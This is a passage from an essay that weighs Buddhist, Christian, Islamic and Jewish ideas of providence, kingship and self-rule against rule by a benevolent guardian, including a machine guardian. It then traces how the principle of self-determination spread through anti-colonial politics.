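But the Buddha tells the story to deflate the pride of brahmins, and he is partly joking. He derives one word for a brahmin scholar from a phrase meaning "these meditate not", and says that such men settled near towns and made books because they could not keep up meditation in the forest. He does not say how the people could dismiss their king, or whether they must consent to his heirs. The people want a king because some have begun to steal, so self-government has instrumental value in the story. The story is good evidence that ancient Buddhists thought of kingship as a human arrangement, but much weaker evidence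 that they wanted people to keep making such arrangements.

### The survivors of the sword

The Cakkavatti-Sīhanāda Sutta is about the decline and recovery of the human race. The translation *The Wheel-Turning Monarch* begins with kings who rule the whole land "without rod or sword". A heavenly wheel appears to each king who does his duty. He must protect everyone in the realm, including beasts and birds, give money to the poor, and ask wise ascetics what he should and should not do. A king's son does not inherit the wheel and must earn it himself.

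Seven kings do this. The eighth governs according to his own ideas, and the people stop prospering. His ministers, who remember the old duties, ask him to consult them. He does, and follows their advice except that he gives nothing to the poor. Poverty spreads, and a man steals because he cannot survive. The king gives him money, then does the same for a second thief. People work out that stealing pays, so the king beheads the third. People then decide to have swords made and to behead anyone they rob. Killing leads to lying, and other vices follow over the generations. People who once lived for eighty thousand years come to live for a hundred, and the Buddha predicts that one day they will live for only ten and will not even have a word for good conduct.

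For seven days, people will take one another for wild beasts and kill one another with swords. A few will hide in forests and mountains, living on roots and fruit, because they want neither to kill nor to be killed. When they come out they will embrace, saying, "Fantastic, dear foe, you live!"

The survivors conclude that they lost so many relatives because of how they behaved, and that they should do something good. They consider what that should be and decide to stop killing. Their children live for twenty years instead of ten. They notice the improvement, work out its cause and ask what else they could give up. They then stop stealing, lying and speaking harshly, and begin to respect their parents again. Over many generations, the human lifespan climbs back to eighty thousand years.

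This is a clear story of collective self-correction. The survivors accept responsibility together, try one change, see what it does and extend it. No king commands them. Bretfeld (2025) points out in *The Dīgha Nikāya* that no Buddha teaches them either, since they recover after the present Buddha's teaching has vanished and before the next Buddha, Metteyya, has appeared. Bretfeld infers that some basic ethics is innate in human beings and does not depend on Buddhism. People who can recover in this way have little need for a guardian to make them good.

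The decline supports the opposite lesson. Bretfeld thinks the main point is that political failure causes the moral collapse, and if one king's neglect can ruin humanity, a reliably good king would be worth a great deal. The introduction to another translation, *The Wheel-turning Emperor*, instead stresses the power of skilful action. Both readings fit, because in the story the king is responsible for starting the decline and ordinary people are responsible for ending it. The king's one omission also suggests why the ruled should have more power than consultation gives them. He asked his ministers, who were not poor, and he could ignore the only advice that poor people would have insisted on.

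Unlike the self-determining people Kant or Engels had in mind, the survivors do not choose among several possible futures. They rediscover the conduct that earlier people practised, and in the sutta the eighth king goes wrong precisely by following his own ideas. The survivors' collective effort makes it possible to have a good king again. When humanity has fully recovered, another wheel-turning king, Saṅkha, rules everyone, and no one in the story minds that he was not elected.

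### The righteous king

The wheel-turning king comes closer to the good guardian than any ruler in the Confucian or Daoist texts, because he rules the whole known world. When he travels east with his wheel, the local rulers say, "We are yours, great king, instruct us." He tells them not to kill, steal, lie, drink or commit sexual misconduct, and to keep taxes as they are. He leaves them in place as vassals. His army travels with him, so they may not be submitting willingly.

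Although the people cannot remove him, the wheel-turning king is less secure than the guardian in two respects. He has to honour principle as an authority over him, and he does not expect to rule for ever. The wheel slips from its place when his life is nearly over, and each of the good kings then shaves his head, puts on a monk's robes and leaves the throne to his son.

Buddhists also ranked kingship below other things. In *The Emperor*, the Buddha says that even a wheel-turning emperor who goes to heaven after death may later be reborn in hell or as an animal. When the householder Citta was dying, spirits urged him to wish to be reborn as such an emperor. In the version on Access to Insight, he answered that even that is impermanent and that one must abandon it too. This makes a king's power look small, but a parliament's power is just as impermanent, so Citta's answer gives no reason to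 prefer either one.

### Modern democrats

Bretfeld notes that modern Buddhist authors still draw on the idea that political failure brings moral decline. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, came from a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable. In October 1956, weeks before he died, he converted to Buddhism with several hundred thousand followers. In *The Buddha and His Dhamma*, he attacked the belief that people are poor because of what they did in past lives, arguing that it lets the state and society escape responsibility for poverty. The sutta of the eighth king supports his view, since the people in it are poor because the king gave them nothing.

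Ambedkar found his democratic precedents mainly in the Buddhist order of monks. In his closing speech to India's Constituent Assembly in November 1949, he said the monks had known parliamentary procedure, including motions, quorums and voting by ballot. He later said he had taken liberty, equality and fraternity from the Buddha, not from the French Revolution.

In the same speech, Ambedkar objected directly to good guardians. He warned Indians against laying their liberties at the feet of even a great man, and said that a nation may be grateful to such a man but cannot give up its liberty out of gratitude, just as nobody can give up their honour. By comparing liberty to honour, he treated self-government as more than a precaution against bad rulers. He cited John Stuart Mill and the Irish leader Daniel O'Connell for these lines, so although the monks gave him a precedent for voting, he drew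 on Europeans for the claim that a free people should refuse even a benefactor. The claim is not parochial, though, because Ambedkar had been humiliated by the caste system and had his own reasons to accept it.

Aung San Suu Kyi used the story of the first king in *In Quest of Democracy*, an essay from the late 1980s that answered the claim of Burma's military rulers that democracy was foreign to the country. She read the bargain over rice as a Buddhist social contract. She also cited the traditional ten duties of kings, the last of which is non-opposition, and took it to mean that a ruler must not oppose the will of the people, who may withdraw their consent. The idea of withdrawing consent goes beyond the sutta, where the people consent once and nobody discusses taking it back. A ruler could also read the tenth duty as forbidding him to oppose what is right, which would leave him to decide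 what is right. Still, her argument needed only to show that a ruler's authority could come from the ruled in Burma's own tradition, and it does.

Aung San Suu Kyi's later career shows how much self-determination depends on who counts as the people. In 2019, as leader of Myanmar's civilian government, she went to The Hague to contest the charge that the country had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the state refuses to recognise as one of its peoples.

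### Valuing without owning

Cummiskey's diagnosis of "me and mine" applies well to that kind of politics. People who love their nation's self-rule because it is theirs may care little about anyone else's, and may enjoy ruling others. But Buddhists must think that one can value a thing without clinging to it, because they praise compassion, and a compassionate person wants other people's suffering to end without regarding those people as possessions.

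One way to distinguish valuing self-rule from clinging to it is to consider someone else's. Suppose a good guardian took over a distant planet whose people had managed their own affairs. Someone who thinks this would be a loss, though she will never meet them, values self-rule for some reason other than its being hers. Someone who objects only when it happens to humanity probably minds losing a privilege. By this test, Yudkowsky's wish for humans to be the main characters looks like clinging, but his wish for them to decide what sort of galaxy to create may not be. Kant's idea that man should have only himself to thank is harder to place, because he values the achievement partly for the pride it allows.

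A Buddhist might reply that the ideal refers to ownership, since it says that humanity should decide its *own* future. But "own" need not imply ownership. One can think it good for children to grow up with their own parents without being a parent or thinking that parents own their children.

Responsibility may even require some identification with a "we". Hanner (2018) argues that for Vasubandhu, the Abhidharma philosopher, people can act morally only if they identify with a persisting self, even though that self is merely conventional. Vasubandhu was writing about individuals, but the survivors of the sword seem to do something similar as a group. Their recovery starts with the thought that *we* suffered this because of what *we* did, and it could not have started with the thought that the group has no ultimate existence.

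This answers the objection that the ideal is a form of clinging, but it doesn't show that the ideal is valuable for its own sake. The best Buddhist reason for valuing people's own effort is that nobody can become free from suffering on someone else's behalf. The Buddha opens and closes the story of the kings by telling his monks to live as their own island and refuge. But a monk can do that under a king, and the effort matters because it leads to freedom from suffering.

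### Raising a machine

A good guardian that fed the poor, consulted the wise and ruled without violence would meet most of the wheel-turning king's duties, and a traditional Buddhist would have few complaints about it. He might notice that it never planned to give up power. He would also doubt the test case itself, since he would not expect any arrangement to last. Ambedkar would reject the guardian, and Meyers's Buddhist would ask only whether life under it helped people to become free.

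Buddhism also raises the question of who is being ruled. Song observes that it treats humans as only one kind of sentient being among many, and the wheel-turning king must protect beasts and birds as well as people. Animals did not choose human rule and cannot end it. For them, a self-governing humanity is already the guardian, and often a bad one, so a Buddhist could ask why humans should insist on a right they have never offered to other sentient beings.

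Recent Buddhist writing on AI pays more attention to relationships than to who rules. In *Is the AI Future Here?*, Peter Hershock, an American philosopher who co-founded the Buddhism & AI Initiative, reports on a 2025 forum in Hong Kong hosted by the Tzu Chi Foundation, a Buddhist charity from Taiwan. Several speakers wanted people to treat AI as a partner, not only a tool. Rey Her, the head of the charity, distinguished the intelligence that finds means from the kinds that articulate values and generate purposes, and said that purposes should come first. Peter Lee, a Hong Kong property developer, hoped that AI would advance humanity's spiritual growth. Hershock takes this to mean that everyone is responsible for AI, not just engineers.

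That is close to collective self-authorship, though he does not say how all of us would exercise the responsibility. The speakers he names were mostly executives, investors and academics. He also found a demonstration of an AI agent that arranges business meetings both impressive and depressing, and saw it as a step towards human obsolescence. He then recalled that more than 40% of East Asians will be over sixty by mid-century, so machines there may do work that there are too few people to do.

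Hershock compares aligning AI, or getting it to act on suitable values, to raising children. He would rather have AI systems learn by emulating human moral sensibilities than have programmers give them fixed rules. Partners in this sense shape each other, and neither has final authority, as a guardian would. But good parents eventually stop making decisions for their children, and some children later take charge of their parents' affairs, usually when the parents can no longer manage. Hershock hopes the partnership will keep developing, but does not say what should happen if one partner outgrows the other.

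## If God guides history, what is left for humanity to decide?

In the Buddhist story, nobody guides the survivors of the sword out of their decline, but most Jews, Christians and Muslims believe that God always guides humanity. Christians call this providence. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* describes a world created unfinished, "in a state of journeying" towards a perfection that God has chosen for it.

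God closely resembles the good guardian. On the usual account, he governs well and listens to prayers, but nobody chose him or can remove him. Believers who are content with this seem to have already given up collective self-authorship.

The argument against human self-determination is that if God has settled where history will end and nothing can defeat his plan, humanity cannot take history anywhere else. If the plan also covers every event on the way, people do not choose how history gets there either, even if they believe they do.

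Centuries before anyone wrote about humanity deciding its own future, theologians argued against the idea that God's guidance leaves people nothing to decide. They objected that a God who settles everything seems to punish people for what he made them do. Most of their arguments are therefore about individual guilt and bear only indirectly on self-government.

### Creatures as causes

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century friar, addresses this problem in the question on God's providence in his *Summa Theologiae*, a major influence on Catholic thought. He distinguishes God's plan for directing things to their ends from governance, the carrying out of that plan. God makes the whole plan himself, down to the smallest thing, but he governs through creatures, so fire really burns wood and parents really bring up their children. Aquinas says God works this way out of generosity, to give creatures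 "the dignity of causal activity", and not from any lack of power.

This reason matters for the good guardian case. An all-powerful God could produce warmth without fire, so if he uses fire anyway, Aquinas must think that being a cause is good in itself. Anyone who agrees has grounds to regret a guardian that does everything for people, however well it does it. But fire also has the dignity of being a cause, though it decides nothing. A guardian could likewise give people this dignity by having them carry out its plans, while making all the decisions itself.

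Aquinas gives human beings more than this in *The Different Kinds of Law*, a later question of the *Summa*. They come under providence in "a more excellent manner" than other creatures because they share in it, using reason to provide for themselves and others. Everyone naturally knows some general principles of right, but these do not settle particular cases, so people have to devise laws. For example, Aquinas writes a few questions later that people know by nature that wrongdoers should be punished, but have to decide how.

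Aquinas thinks, though, that human beings do not choose their final end. In his view they exist for eternal happiness with God, which is beyond their natural powers, and their judgements are too uncertain to guide them there, so God adds a law of his own. Aquinas compares the law of Moses to a child's tutor, and the law of Christ to the condition of a grown man who no longer has one. People can outgrow one form of guidance, but God still commands them, as a father commands the adults in his household.

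Aquinas also thinks that God's plan includes what people freely decide. He considers the objection that human affairs fall outside providence because the Bible says God left man "in the hand of his own counsel". He replies that the phrase describes how people act. Unlike a stone, which can only fall, a person deliberates and chooses, but God also causes the choice. God wills some things to happen necessarily and others contingently, meaning that they could have gone otherwise, and he supplies suitable causes for each. On this view, God wills both that a woman marry and that she do so freely.

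His illustration makes this harder to accept. A master sends two servants to the same place without telling either about the other, so they think they have met by chance. If a human ruler treated a whole people like this, most of them would feel manipulated when they found out.

The Durham theologian Rik Van Nieuwenhove argues that modern readers have misunderstood this kind of causation. He thinks that for Aquinas, God moves things mainly as the goal that attracts them, and that God can be the universal cause without predetermining every event. This reading would leave people far more to decide. Van Nieuwenhove presents it more as theology that draws on Aquinas than as a history of what Aquinas thought. That is wise, because Aquinas does write that no effect can escape the universal cause's ordering.

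John Calvin, who led the Protestant Reformation in Geneva, was blunter. In a chapter of his *Institutes of the Christian Religion* titled *The World, Created by God, Still Cherished and Protected by Him*, he attacked both the belief in fortune and the philosophers who allowed God only a vague general government. In the seminary lecture *Calvin's Institutes*, Calhoun (2005) quotes Calvin's remark that providence belongs "no less to His hands than to His eyes", meaning that God does more than foresee events. Calvin imagines a merchant who wanders away from his companions in a wood, meets robbers and dies. He holds that God decreed this death, though it looks like bad luck.

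Calvin denied that this makes prudence pointless. He argued that God fixed the length of each life, but also entrusted each person with looking after it and supplied warnings and remedies to help. Someone who refuses medicine because God has already decided the outcome forgets that God may have decided to heal him by medicine. This is a good answer to fatalism, the belief that the same thing will happen whatever anyone does. It doesn't make people the ultimate source of what happens, since God decided on the medicine as well. The theologian Terry J. Wright, quoted on the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2022), finds it unclear how much creatures really cause in Calvin's system. Wright notes that Calvin answered the charge of fatalism somewhat angrily and always insisted that people are responsible for what they do.

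Calvin's belief in God's complete control did not lead him to trust human rulers. Near the end of the *Institutes* he says that government by several people is safer than government by one, because they can admonish and restrain one another. His argument rests on human vice, so it would not apply to a ruler without vices, though he would not have believed such a ruler existed.

Modern Catholic teaching sounds closer to self-authorship. In *Gaudium et spes* (1965), the bishops of the Second Vatican Council taught that human progress can serve true happiness, but warned that humanity's new power "threatens to destroy the race itself". They also welcomed the growing number of people who know themselves to be "the authors and the artisans of the culture of their community". In the Catechism, God gives human beings a free share in his providence so that, as his co-workers, they can "complete the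 work of creation".

Catholics also take a political lesson from the way God governs. God could keep all power to himself, but gives every creature the functions it can perform, and human rulers should do the same. Under this principle, called subsidiarity, a larger body should help a smaller one that is struggling, but should not take over what the smaller one can do. This is the best argument in the Christian sources against rule by a good guardian. If even a ruler who cannot go wrong leaves decisions to his subjects, a lesser ruler has less excuse for taking them away. The argument holds even when the guardian would decide better, because subsidiarity depends on whether the smaller body can do the job, not whether it would do it best. But the argument does not apply where humanity cannot do the job at all. Someone who thought people would never manage to abolish war could use the same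 principle to justify handing that task to a guardian.

### Who makes a human act?

Muslim theologians debated the same problem from the eighth century onwards. The Muʿtazilites, a school that began in Basra, held that a just God would not punish people for acts he himself had produced. Since God does punish wrongdoers, they concluded that people must produce their own acts, using a power that God gives them.

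Abū al-Ḥasan al-Ashʿarī, who trained as a Muʿtazilite and broke with the school in the early tenth century, thought its teaching that people create their own acts made them rival creators to God. In Qurʾan 37:96, Abraham tells idolaters that God created them and what they do (or "what they make", since the Arabic allows both). Al-Ashʿarī held that God creates human acts along with everything else. But people can tell the difference between trembling and walking, and he explained this by saying that when someone walks, God also creates in that person the power to do so. The person "acquires" the act and has to answer for it. Critics asked what this power is for if it doesn't produce the act, and Arabic writers came to use al-Ashʿarī's acquisition as a byword for an idea too subtle to grasp.

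Later writers tell a story about al-Ashʿarī's break with the Muʿtazilites, though historians doubt it. Some Muʿtazilites believed that God must do what is best for each person. In the story, al-Ashʿarī asks his teacher about three brothers, of whom one died a believer, one an unbeliever and one a child. The child complains that he never had the chance to earn the believer's reward, and God answers that he would have grown up to be an unbeliever, so an early death was best for him. The unbeliever then asks from hell why God did not kill him as a child too, and the teacher has no reply.

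The story criticizes a doctrine about God, but it raises the same difficulty for a guardian that foresees what people will do and always acts for their good. Such a guardian would often have to stop them from choosing. The Muʿtazilites wanted people to be the real makers of their acts and God to secure each person's good, but these two aims are hard to combine.

The Ashʿarite view prevailed among Sunni Muslims, along with the related Māturīdī view, which gives human choice more weight. Little about politics follows from this. The caliph al-Maʾmūn, who favoured several Muʿtazilite doctrines, began an inquisition in 833 to make scholars profess one of them. The Muʿtazilites held that people create their own acts, without concluding that subjects should have a say in how their ruler governs.

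### God's deputies

A different Islamic argument concerns humanity's position on earth. In Qurʾan 2:30 God tells the angels that he will place a *khalīfa* there. The angels ask why he would choose a creature that will spread corruption and shed blood, when they already praise him. God answers that he knows what they do not, then teaches Adam the names of all things, which the angels cannot recite.

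*Khalīfa*, the source of the English word "caliph", can mean a successor or a deputy. Early commentators often took Adam to be the successor of creatures who had lived on earth before him. According to a widespread report, Abū Bakr, the first caliph, objected to being called God's *khalīfa* and said he was only the Prophet's. The reading of the verse that most modern Muslims know, in which all human beings are God's deputies on earth, has old roots but became dominant much later.

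On that reading, the angels are proposing something like the good guardian case. They offer God a well-behaved world, and he prefers one with a deputy who may shed blood. His only explanation is to show that Adam can learn. So the passage gives a believer a reason to think that human agency is worth some bloodshed, though why it is worth that remains unclear.

Reformers since the nineteenth century have quoted another verse, 13:11, even more often to urge Muslims to stop waiting for rescue. It says that God does not change the condition of a people until they change what is in themselves. Many older commentators had read it as a warning that God leaves a people its blessings until it turns to sin, which fits a similar verse, 8:53, about God's favour. The second half of 13:11 also limits what people can do, because nobody can turn back a misfortune that God wills for a people.

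Muhammad Iqbal, the poet and philosopher of British India, took the verse furthest. In *The Reconstruction of Religious Thought in Islam*, he says that human beings are to shape their own destiny and that of the universe, and that God "becomes a co-worker with him, provided man takes the initiative". In Catholic teaching people are God's co-workers, and Iqbal nearly reverses the roles. He had studied in Cambridge and Munich and argued with the ideas of Nietzsche and Bergson, so European thought clearly influenced his position. But he also thought he had found it in the Qurʾan, and gave reasons that a Muslim who had never read Nietzsche could accept.

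Abul Aʿla Mawdudi, a journalist who founded the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami in 1941, gave the deputy much less freedom. In *The Political Theory of Islam*, he argues that sovereignty belongs to God alone, so no king, parliament or people may claim it. Even the whole Muslim community cannot change one of God's explicit commands. Yet he denies that any person or class inherits the right to rule for God. In his view, God made all believers his deputies, and each hands over a share of that responsibility to a ruler whom the believers choose and can depose. Mawdudi called this system theo-democracy.

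Mawdudi thus rejects both human authorship and guardianship. People may not decide what the law is for, but they do decide who governs, and a ruler they could not remove would be taking something that belongs to each of them. However, he did not give everyone this right. The *khalīfa* of 2:30 is Adam, the ancestor of everyone, but Mawdudi relied on 24:55, where God promises succession on earth to those who believe. He accordingly kept non-Muslims out of the highest offices, and in his state they would have no say in choosing their rulers.

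Khaled Abou El Fadl, a scholar of Islamic law at the University of California, Los Angeles, attacks the premise about sovereignty in *Islam and the Challenge of Democracy* (2004). He agrees that God's law is perfect but says that no human being has perfect access to it, so whatever a state enforces is somebody's fallible understanding of that law. Calling it God's own legislation, he argues, lets rulers escape blame. He retells a story in which opponents of the caliph ʿAlī accused him of letting men judge a dispute that only God could judge. ʿAlī brought out a copy of the Qurʾan and ordered it to speak to the people. When they protested that it was only ink and paper, he answered that human beings must give it effect with their limited judgement.

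If this is right, "God is sovereign" can't settle who should govern, because every candidate is a human interpreter. Abou El Fadl prefers democracy because it gives everyone equal rights to speak, associate and vote, which offers the best chance of justice, and because it does not make God responsible for human injustice. The first reason is instrumental, but the second would apply even to a government that did well. By the same reasoning, a machine that had read every commentary would still be interpreting, and people who obeyed it as God's voice would make the mistake ʿAlī exposed.

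### "It is not in heaven"

In the Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and argument, a group of rabbis overrules God (Bava Metzia 59b). Rabbi Eliezer holds that an oven cut into sections and put back together with sand cannot become ritually impure, and all his colleagues disagree. When his arguments fail, he calls for signs. A carob tree leaps a hundred cubits, a stream runs backwards and the walls of the study house start to lean, but his colleagues reply each time that this proves nothing. Finally, a voice from heaven announces that the law agrees with Rabbi Eliezer. Rabbi Joshua stands and says, "It is not in heaven," and the majority keeps to its ruling.

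He is quoting Deuteronomy, where Moses tells the Israelites that God's commandment is within their reach. A later rabbi explains that God gave the Torah at Sinai and wrote in it that judges should follow the majority, so they need not listen to heavenly voices. The prophet Elijah afterwards reports that God laughed and said, "My children have defeated me."

This story comes closer to the good guardian case than any other religious text discussed here. The rabbis know that the voice comes from a being wiser and better than they are, yet they refuse to let it decide, and the being is pleased. But they claim only a limited authority, because they are applying a law that God gave, by a procedure that they say God laid down, and only learned men have a vote. They then excommunicate Rabbi Eliezer, and his grief brings disaster, including the death of Rabban Gamaliel, the head of the court. When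 a storm at sea threatens to drown him, Gamaliel pleads that he acted only to stop disputes from multiplying in Israel. He appeals to results, whereas Rabbi Joshua argues about who has the right to decide and does not say that anything will go better because of it.

In 1 Samuel 8 the people reject God's rule more directly. The prophet Samuel has grown old, his sons take bribes, and the elders ask him for a king "like all the nations". God tells Samuel that the people have rejected God, not Samuel, as their king. Samuel warns them that a king will take their sons for his chariots, their daughters for his kitchens, their best fields and a tenth of their flocks, until they are his slaves. The people insist, and God tells Samuel to give them a king.

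God is a guardian here whom the people can dismiss, at least as their king, and he grants their request while telling them it is foolish. A defender of self-determination can point out that God respects a decision he considers foolish, but the people are choosing to have someone decide for them, and God treats their wish as a kind of desertion. Isaac Abravanel, who had served the kings of Portugal and Spain as a financier before the expulsion of the Jews in 1492, concluded from such passages that Israel never needed a king. He preferred officials who share power for short terms, citing Venice and Florence as examples.

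Some ancient rabbis went further and treated the request for a king as close to idolatry. The historian Eric Nelson argues in *The Hebrew Republic* that seventeenth-century Protestant scholars found this reading in rabbinic commentary, and that it helped turn the preference for republics into the claim that monarchy is always illegitimate. John Milton used the rabbis' reading in 1651 to defend the execution of Charles I.

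### Authors and deputies

In most of these accounts, humanity is more like a steward who runs an estate for its owner than like an author, who answers to nobody for the plot. A steward may have to make very large decisions, as people do when they draft laws or decide whether to go to war, but the owner has said what the estate is for and will ask for an account at the end.

The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. Collective self-authorship doesn't require people to invent good and evil. Most of its secular defenders also think humanity chooses under standards it did not make, and that some futures are better than others whatever anyone decides. The views differ more in how much those standards leave open. Mawdudi thinks a great deal is already settled for God's deputies, while Iqbal thinks they have the universe left to finish.

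A steward also cannot give away his post, whereas an author may give up writing and sell the rights. Lawyers have an old maxim that a delegate cannot delegate. In practice stewards often hire help, but the help answers to them. So if God appointed humanity as steward, people may hand tasks to a ruler or a machine as long as they can take them back, as Mawdudi's believers can. A permanent transfer would be abdication, even to someone who would govern better.

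Stewardship gives a believer a reason to refuse even a good guardian without mistrusting it. Few secular arguments do this. But stewardship doesn't give self-authorship final value, since humans hold the role because God wants them to, and should give it up if God wanted a new steward. Aquinas's idea that God gives creatures the dignity of being causes, and the principle of subsidiarity that follows from it, are a better foundation for final value, because on that view God has a reason to want stewards at all.

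### Trusting a creature

Someone who has accepted God's guidance might still seem to have little reason to refuse a wise ruler or machine, and scripture offers some support for this view. In Isaiah 45, God calls Cyrus, the Persian king who let the Jews return from exile, his anointed, and says that Cyrus does not know him. Cyrus was a foreign conqueror whom the Jews had not chosen, rather like the kings to whom Heaven gave its mandate in China. A believer cannot rule out that God would work through a machine.

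In the lectures that became *Islamic Government* (1970), Ayatollah Khomeini argued that God's rule requires a human guardian. Twelver Shiʿi Muslims believe that God appointed a line of imams to lead the community, and that the last has been in hiding since the ninth century. Khomeini held that qualified jurists must govern in the meantime, and that a nation's guardian has the same duty and position as the guardian of a minor. Iran's 1979 constitution put a jurist at the head of the state. Under article 56 of the same constitution, sovereignty belongs to God, who "has made man master of his own social destiny", and nobody may take this right away. Khomeini's followers see no contradiction between these provisions, but Abou El Fadl would object that the jurist is claiming to know God's mind.

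God could work through a ruler without approving of that ruler. Calvin thought that God worked through robbers who kill a merchant, yet he wanted robbers punished. So even if a machine took power and governed well, a believer could not conclude from its success that people had been right to let it rule.

God also differs from any created guardian. Aquinas holds that God gives people the power to choose and sustains it while they use it, so people still make the decisions that God causes. Because a ruler or a machine is itself a created thing, when it decides something for people, they do not decide it themselves. If Aquinas is right, trust in providence gives nobody a reason to accept a created guardian. Someone who does not believe his account of freedom will think the two cases more alike, and should then find God's guidance as troubling as a machine's.

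The charge of idolatry adds to this. Idolaters make a thing with their own hands and then rely on it as they should rely only on God. This fits a machine guardian better than a king. But the charge is about how people regard their ruler, and they could obey a guardian for its competence, as they obey a traffic light, without expecting salvation from it.

Leo XIV's encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), gives more weight to what machines lack. They have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. On 30 October 2026 he addressed a Vatican meeting on AI (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He began by saying that the future of AI "is not pre-determined" and depends on human choices, so people are responsible for guiding its uses and sometimes refusing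 them. *Report from the Vatican* (2026), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, prints the address's main points in English and describes a private session earlier that day, where Marcus too complained that people take AI's present path for granted.

A pope can believe in providence and still say, without contradiction, that the future is open, because in Aquinas's account God's plan includes contingent events that come about through human choices.

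Leo XIV also says that people must never delegate decisions that affect human life, freedom or the use of force. Such decisions must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". Governing humanity requires making them, so in practice the rule excludes a machine guardian. He wants states to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and he demands institutions, especially international ones, through which people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

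Some of his reasons would not apply to a good guardian. He fears powerful systems whose consequences nobody can foresee or control, and a guardian that was certain to govern well would remove part of that fear. But his objection to giving AI systems rights or legal personhood would still apply. He argues that doing so could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". On this view, a person harmed by a decision should be able to find a human who answers for it. The objection depends on his claim that machines do not know what responsibility is, and he would have to reconsider it if one did.

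Human oversight also gives people less than authorship. An official who reviews a machine's proposals and can reject them is consenting to what the machine proposes, and Leo XIV would presumably accept that in many cases. He insists that someone must be able to refuse a proposal, but is less definite about who should make it.

He also does not oppose all authority that cannot be removed, since he holds it himself. Only cardinals vote for a pope, and under canon law nobody can depose him. Catholics accept this because they believe Christ founded the office and protects it from certain errors in teaching. They have no such assurance about a pope's other decisions, and the encyclical gives them no reason to expect it of a machine.

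## Why did peoples outside the West take up self-determination?

On 14 December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that every people has a right to govern itself. Burma, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Ireland and India voted in favor, and no country voted against. The scriptures and classics these countries had inherited mention no such right, and the delegates' term for it, self-determination, came from German philosophy.

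The vote concerned the self-determination of each people, not of humanity. It is still the closest that most of the world's governments have come to endorsing self-determination for humanity, and they took that position against empires that described their rule as guardianship.

### How the phrase travelled

In *Self-Determination*, Eric D. Weitz (2015) traces the idea from the German Enlightenment, where it concerned individuals, through Kant and Johann Gottlieb Fichte to the nineteenth-century socialists. He finds that by the First World War it had become mainly a doctrine about groups. Fichte's career suggests that, even in Europe, foreign occupation helped bring about this change. In the 1790s he built a philosophy on the free activity of the self. In the winter of 1807, with French troops occupying Berlin, he began lecturing on how the German nation could remake itself.

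Weitz stresses the harm that came with this change. Twentieth-century advocates said that national liberation would lead smoothly to individual rights, but the doctrine used to free one national or racial group could also justify brutally excluding others.

Socialists disagreed about whether to support national independence. Rosa Luxemburg thought that doing so was a concession to the bourgeoisie. Lenin answered in 1914 that oppressed nations had to free themselves before the world's workers could unite (Calculli, *Self-Determination*). He valued self-determination as a means to an end, and he expected nations to merge eventually.

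Knudsen, in *Moments of Self-determination*, finds that the American president Woodrow Wilson brought the phrase "self-determination" into international use in 1918, partly in reaction to Lenin. According to Lynch (2002), in *Woodrow Wilson and the principle of 'national self-determination'*, Wilson had not considered whether a nation was an ethnic group or a body of citizens, and he did not mean to dissolve his allies' empires. The political theorist Adom Getachew (2019) argues in *Worldmaking after Empire* that Wilson and the South African statesman Jan Smuts removed the revolutionary part of Lenin's version and left a principle that applied differently to different races and was fully compatible with empire.

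The Covenant of the League of Nations, which both men helped to write, supports her argument. It placed Germany's colonies and parts of the Ottoman Empire under "advanced nations", which would exercise "tutelage" over peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" and treat their well-being as "a sacred trust of civilisation". For some former Ottoman territories, the powers had to consider the inhabitants' wishes when choosing who would rule them. An American commission consulted people in Syria in 1919 and reported strong opposition to French rule, but France received Syria anyway.

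Others had taken Wilson at his word. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, dozens of self-rule leagues in India petitioned the peace conference, but Britain refused to let the Indian National Congress send its own representatives. Chinese activists based their petitions on Wilson's wartime messages. In Korea, which Japan ruled, thirty-three leaders signed a declaration of independence on 1 March 1919, and Japan crushed the protests that followed. The historian Erez Manela wrote the standard account of these hopes, and ISSF's *Roundtable X 7* discusses how disappointment then moved anti-colonial politics to the left.

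### From a principle to a right

In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised to respect every people's right to choose its form of government. Churchill soon told Parliament that he had been thinking of the countries under Nazi rule. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations included "equal rights and self-determination of peoples" among its purposes, but they also kept a system of trusteeship much like the League of Nations'. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 does not mention self-determination.

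Asian and African governments then set out to make the principle a right. Twenty-nine of them met at Bandung, Indonesia, in April 1955. Their final communiqué (Asian-African Conference, 1955) called colonialism "in all its manifestations" an evil and described self-determination as a prerequisite of all other human rights. By this reasoning, self-determination is valuable at least partly as a means to other rights, because people who do not control their own state have nobody to secure their freedom of speech or their schooling.

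The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the granting of independence to colonial countries and peoples* (1960), resolution 1514, began as a Soviet proposal, but the Assembly adopted a text that Asian and African states had written. Eighty-nine states voted for it and nine abstained: Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration affirms that all peoples have the right to self-determination and adds that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

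This sentence overturned the League's reasoning, under which a people had to show that it could govern itself well before it was allowed to govern itself. Dropping that requirement would seem odd to someone who cared only about good government, but there is also an instrumental case for it, because the colonial powers set the standard, judged whether peoples met it, and had every reason to decide that they didn't.

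In 1966 the Assembly put the right into two treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Both begin with the same article, under which every people has this right and may therefore decide its own political status and path of development. *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the End of Empire in the 1970s* describes how Britain resisted, arguing that rights belong to individuals and that self-determination was a non-binding principle. British officials later gave way, deciding they had "more to gain than lose", since most of the remaining colonies were tiny and would probably stay close to Britain even if they became independent.

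### Persuasion, borrowing and a shared objection

One explanation is that Europeans and Americans discovered the value of self-determination and persuaded the rest of the world of it. Another is that colonised peoples used their rulers' language because their rulers would understand it and be embarrassed to refuse demands made in it. A third is that people nearly everywhere object to being ruled by others, and would have fought for independence under another name if the phrase "self-determination" had never reached them. All three can be partly true, but they predict different things.

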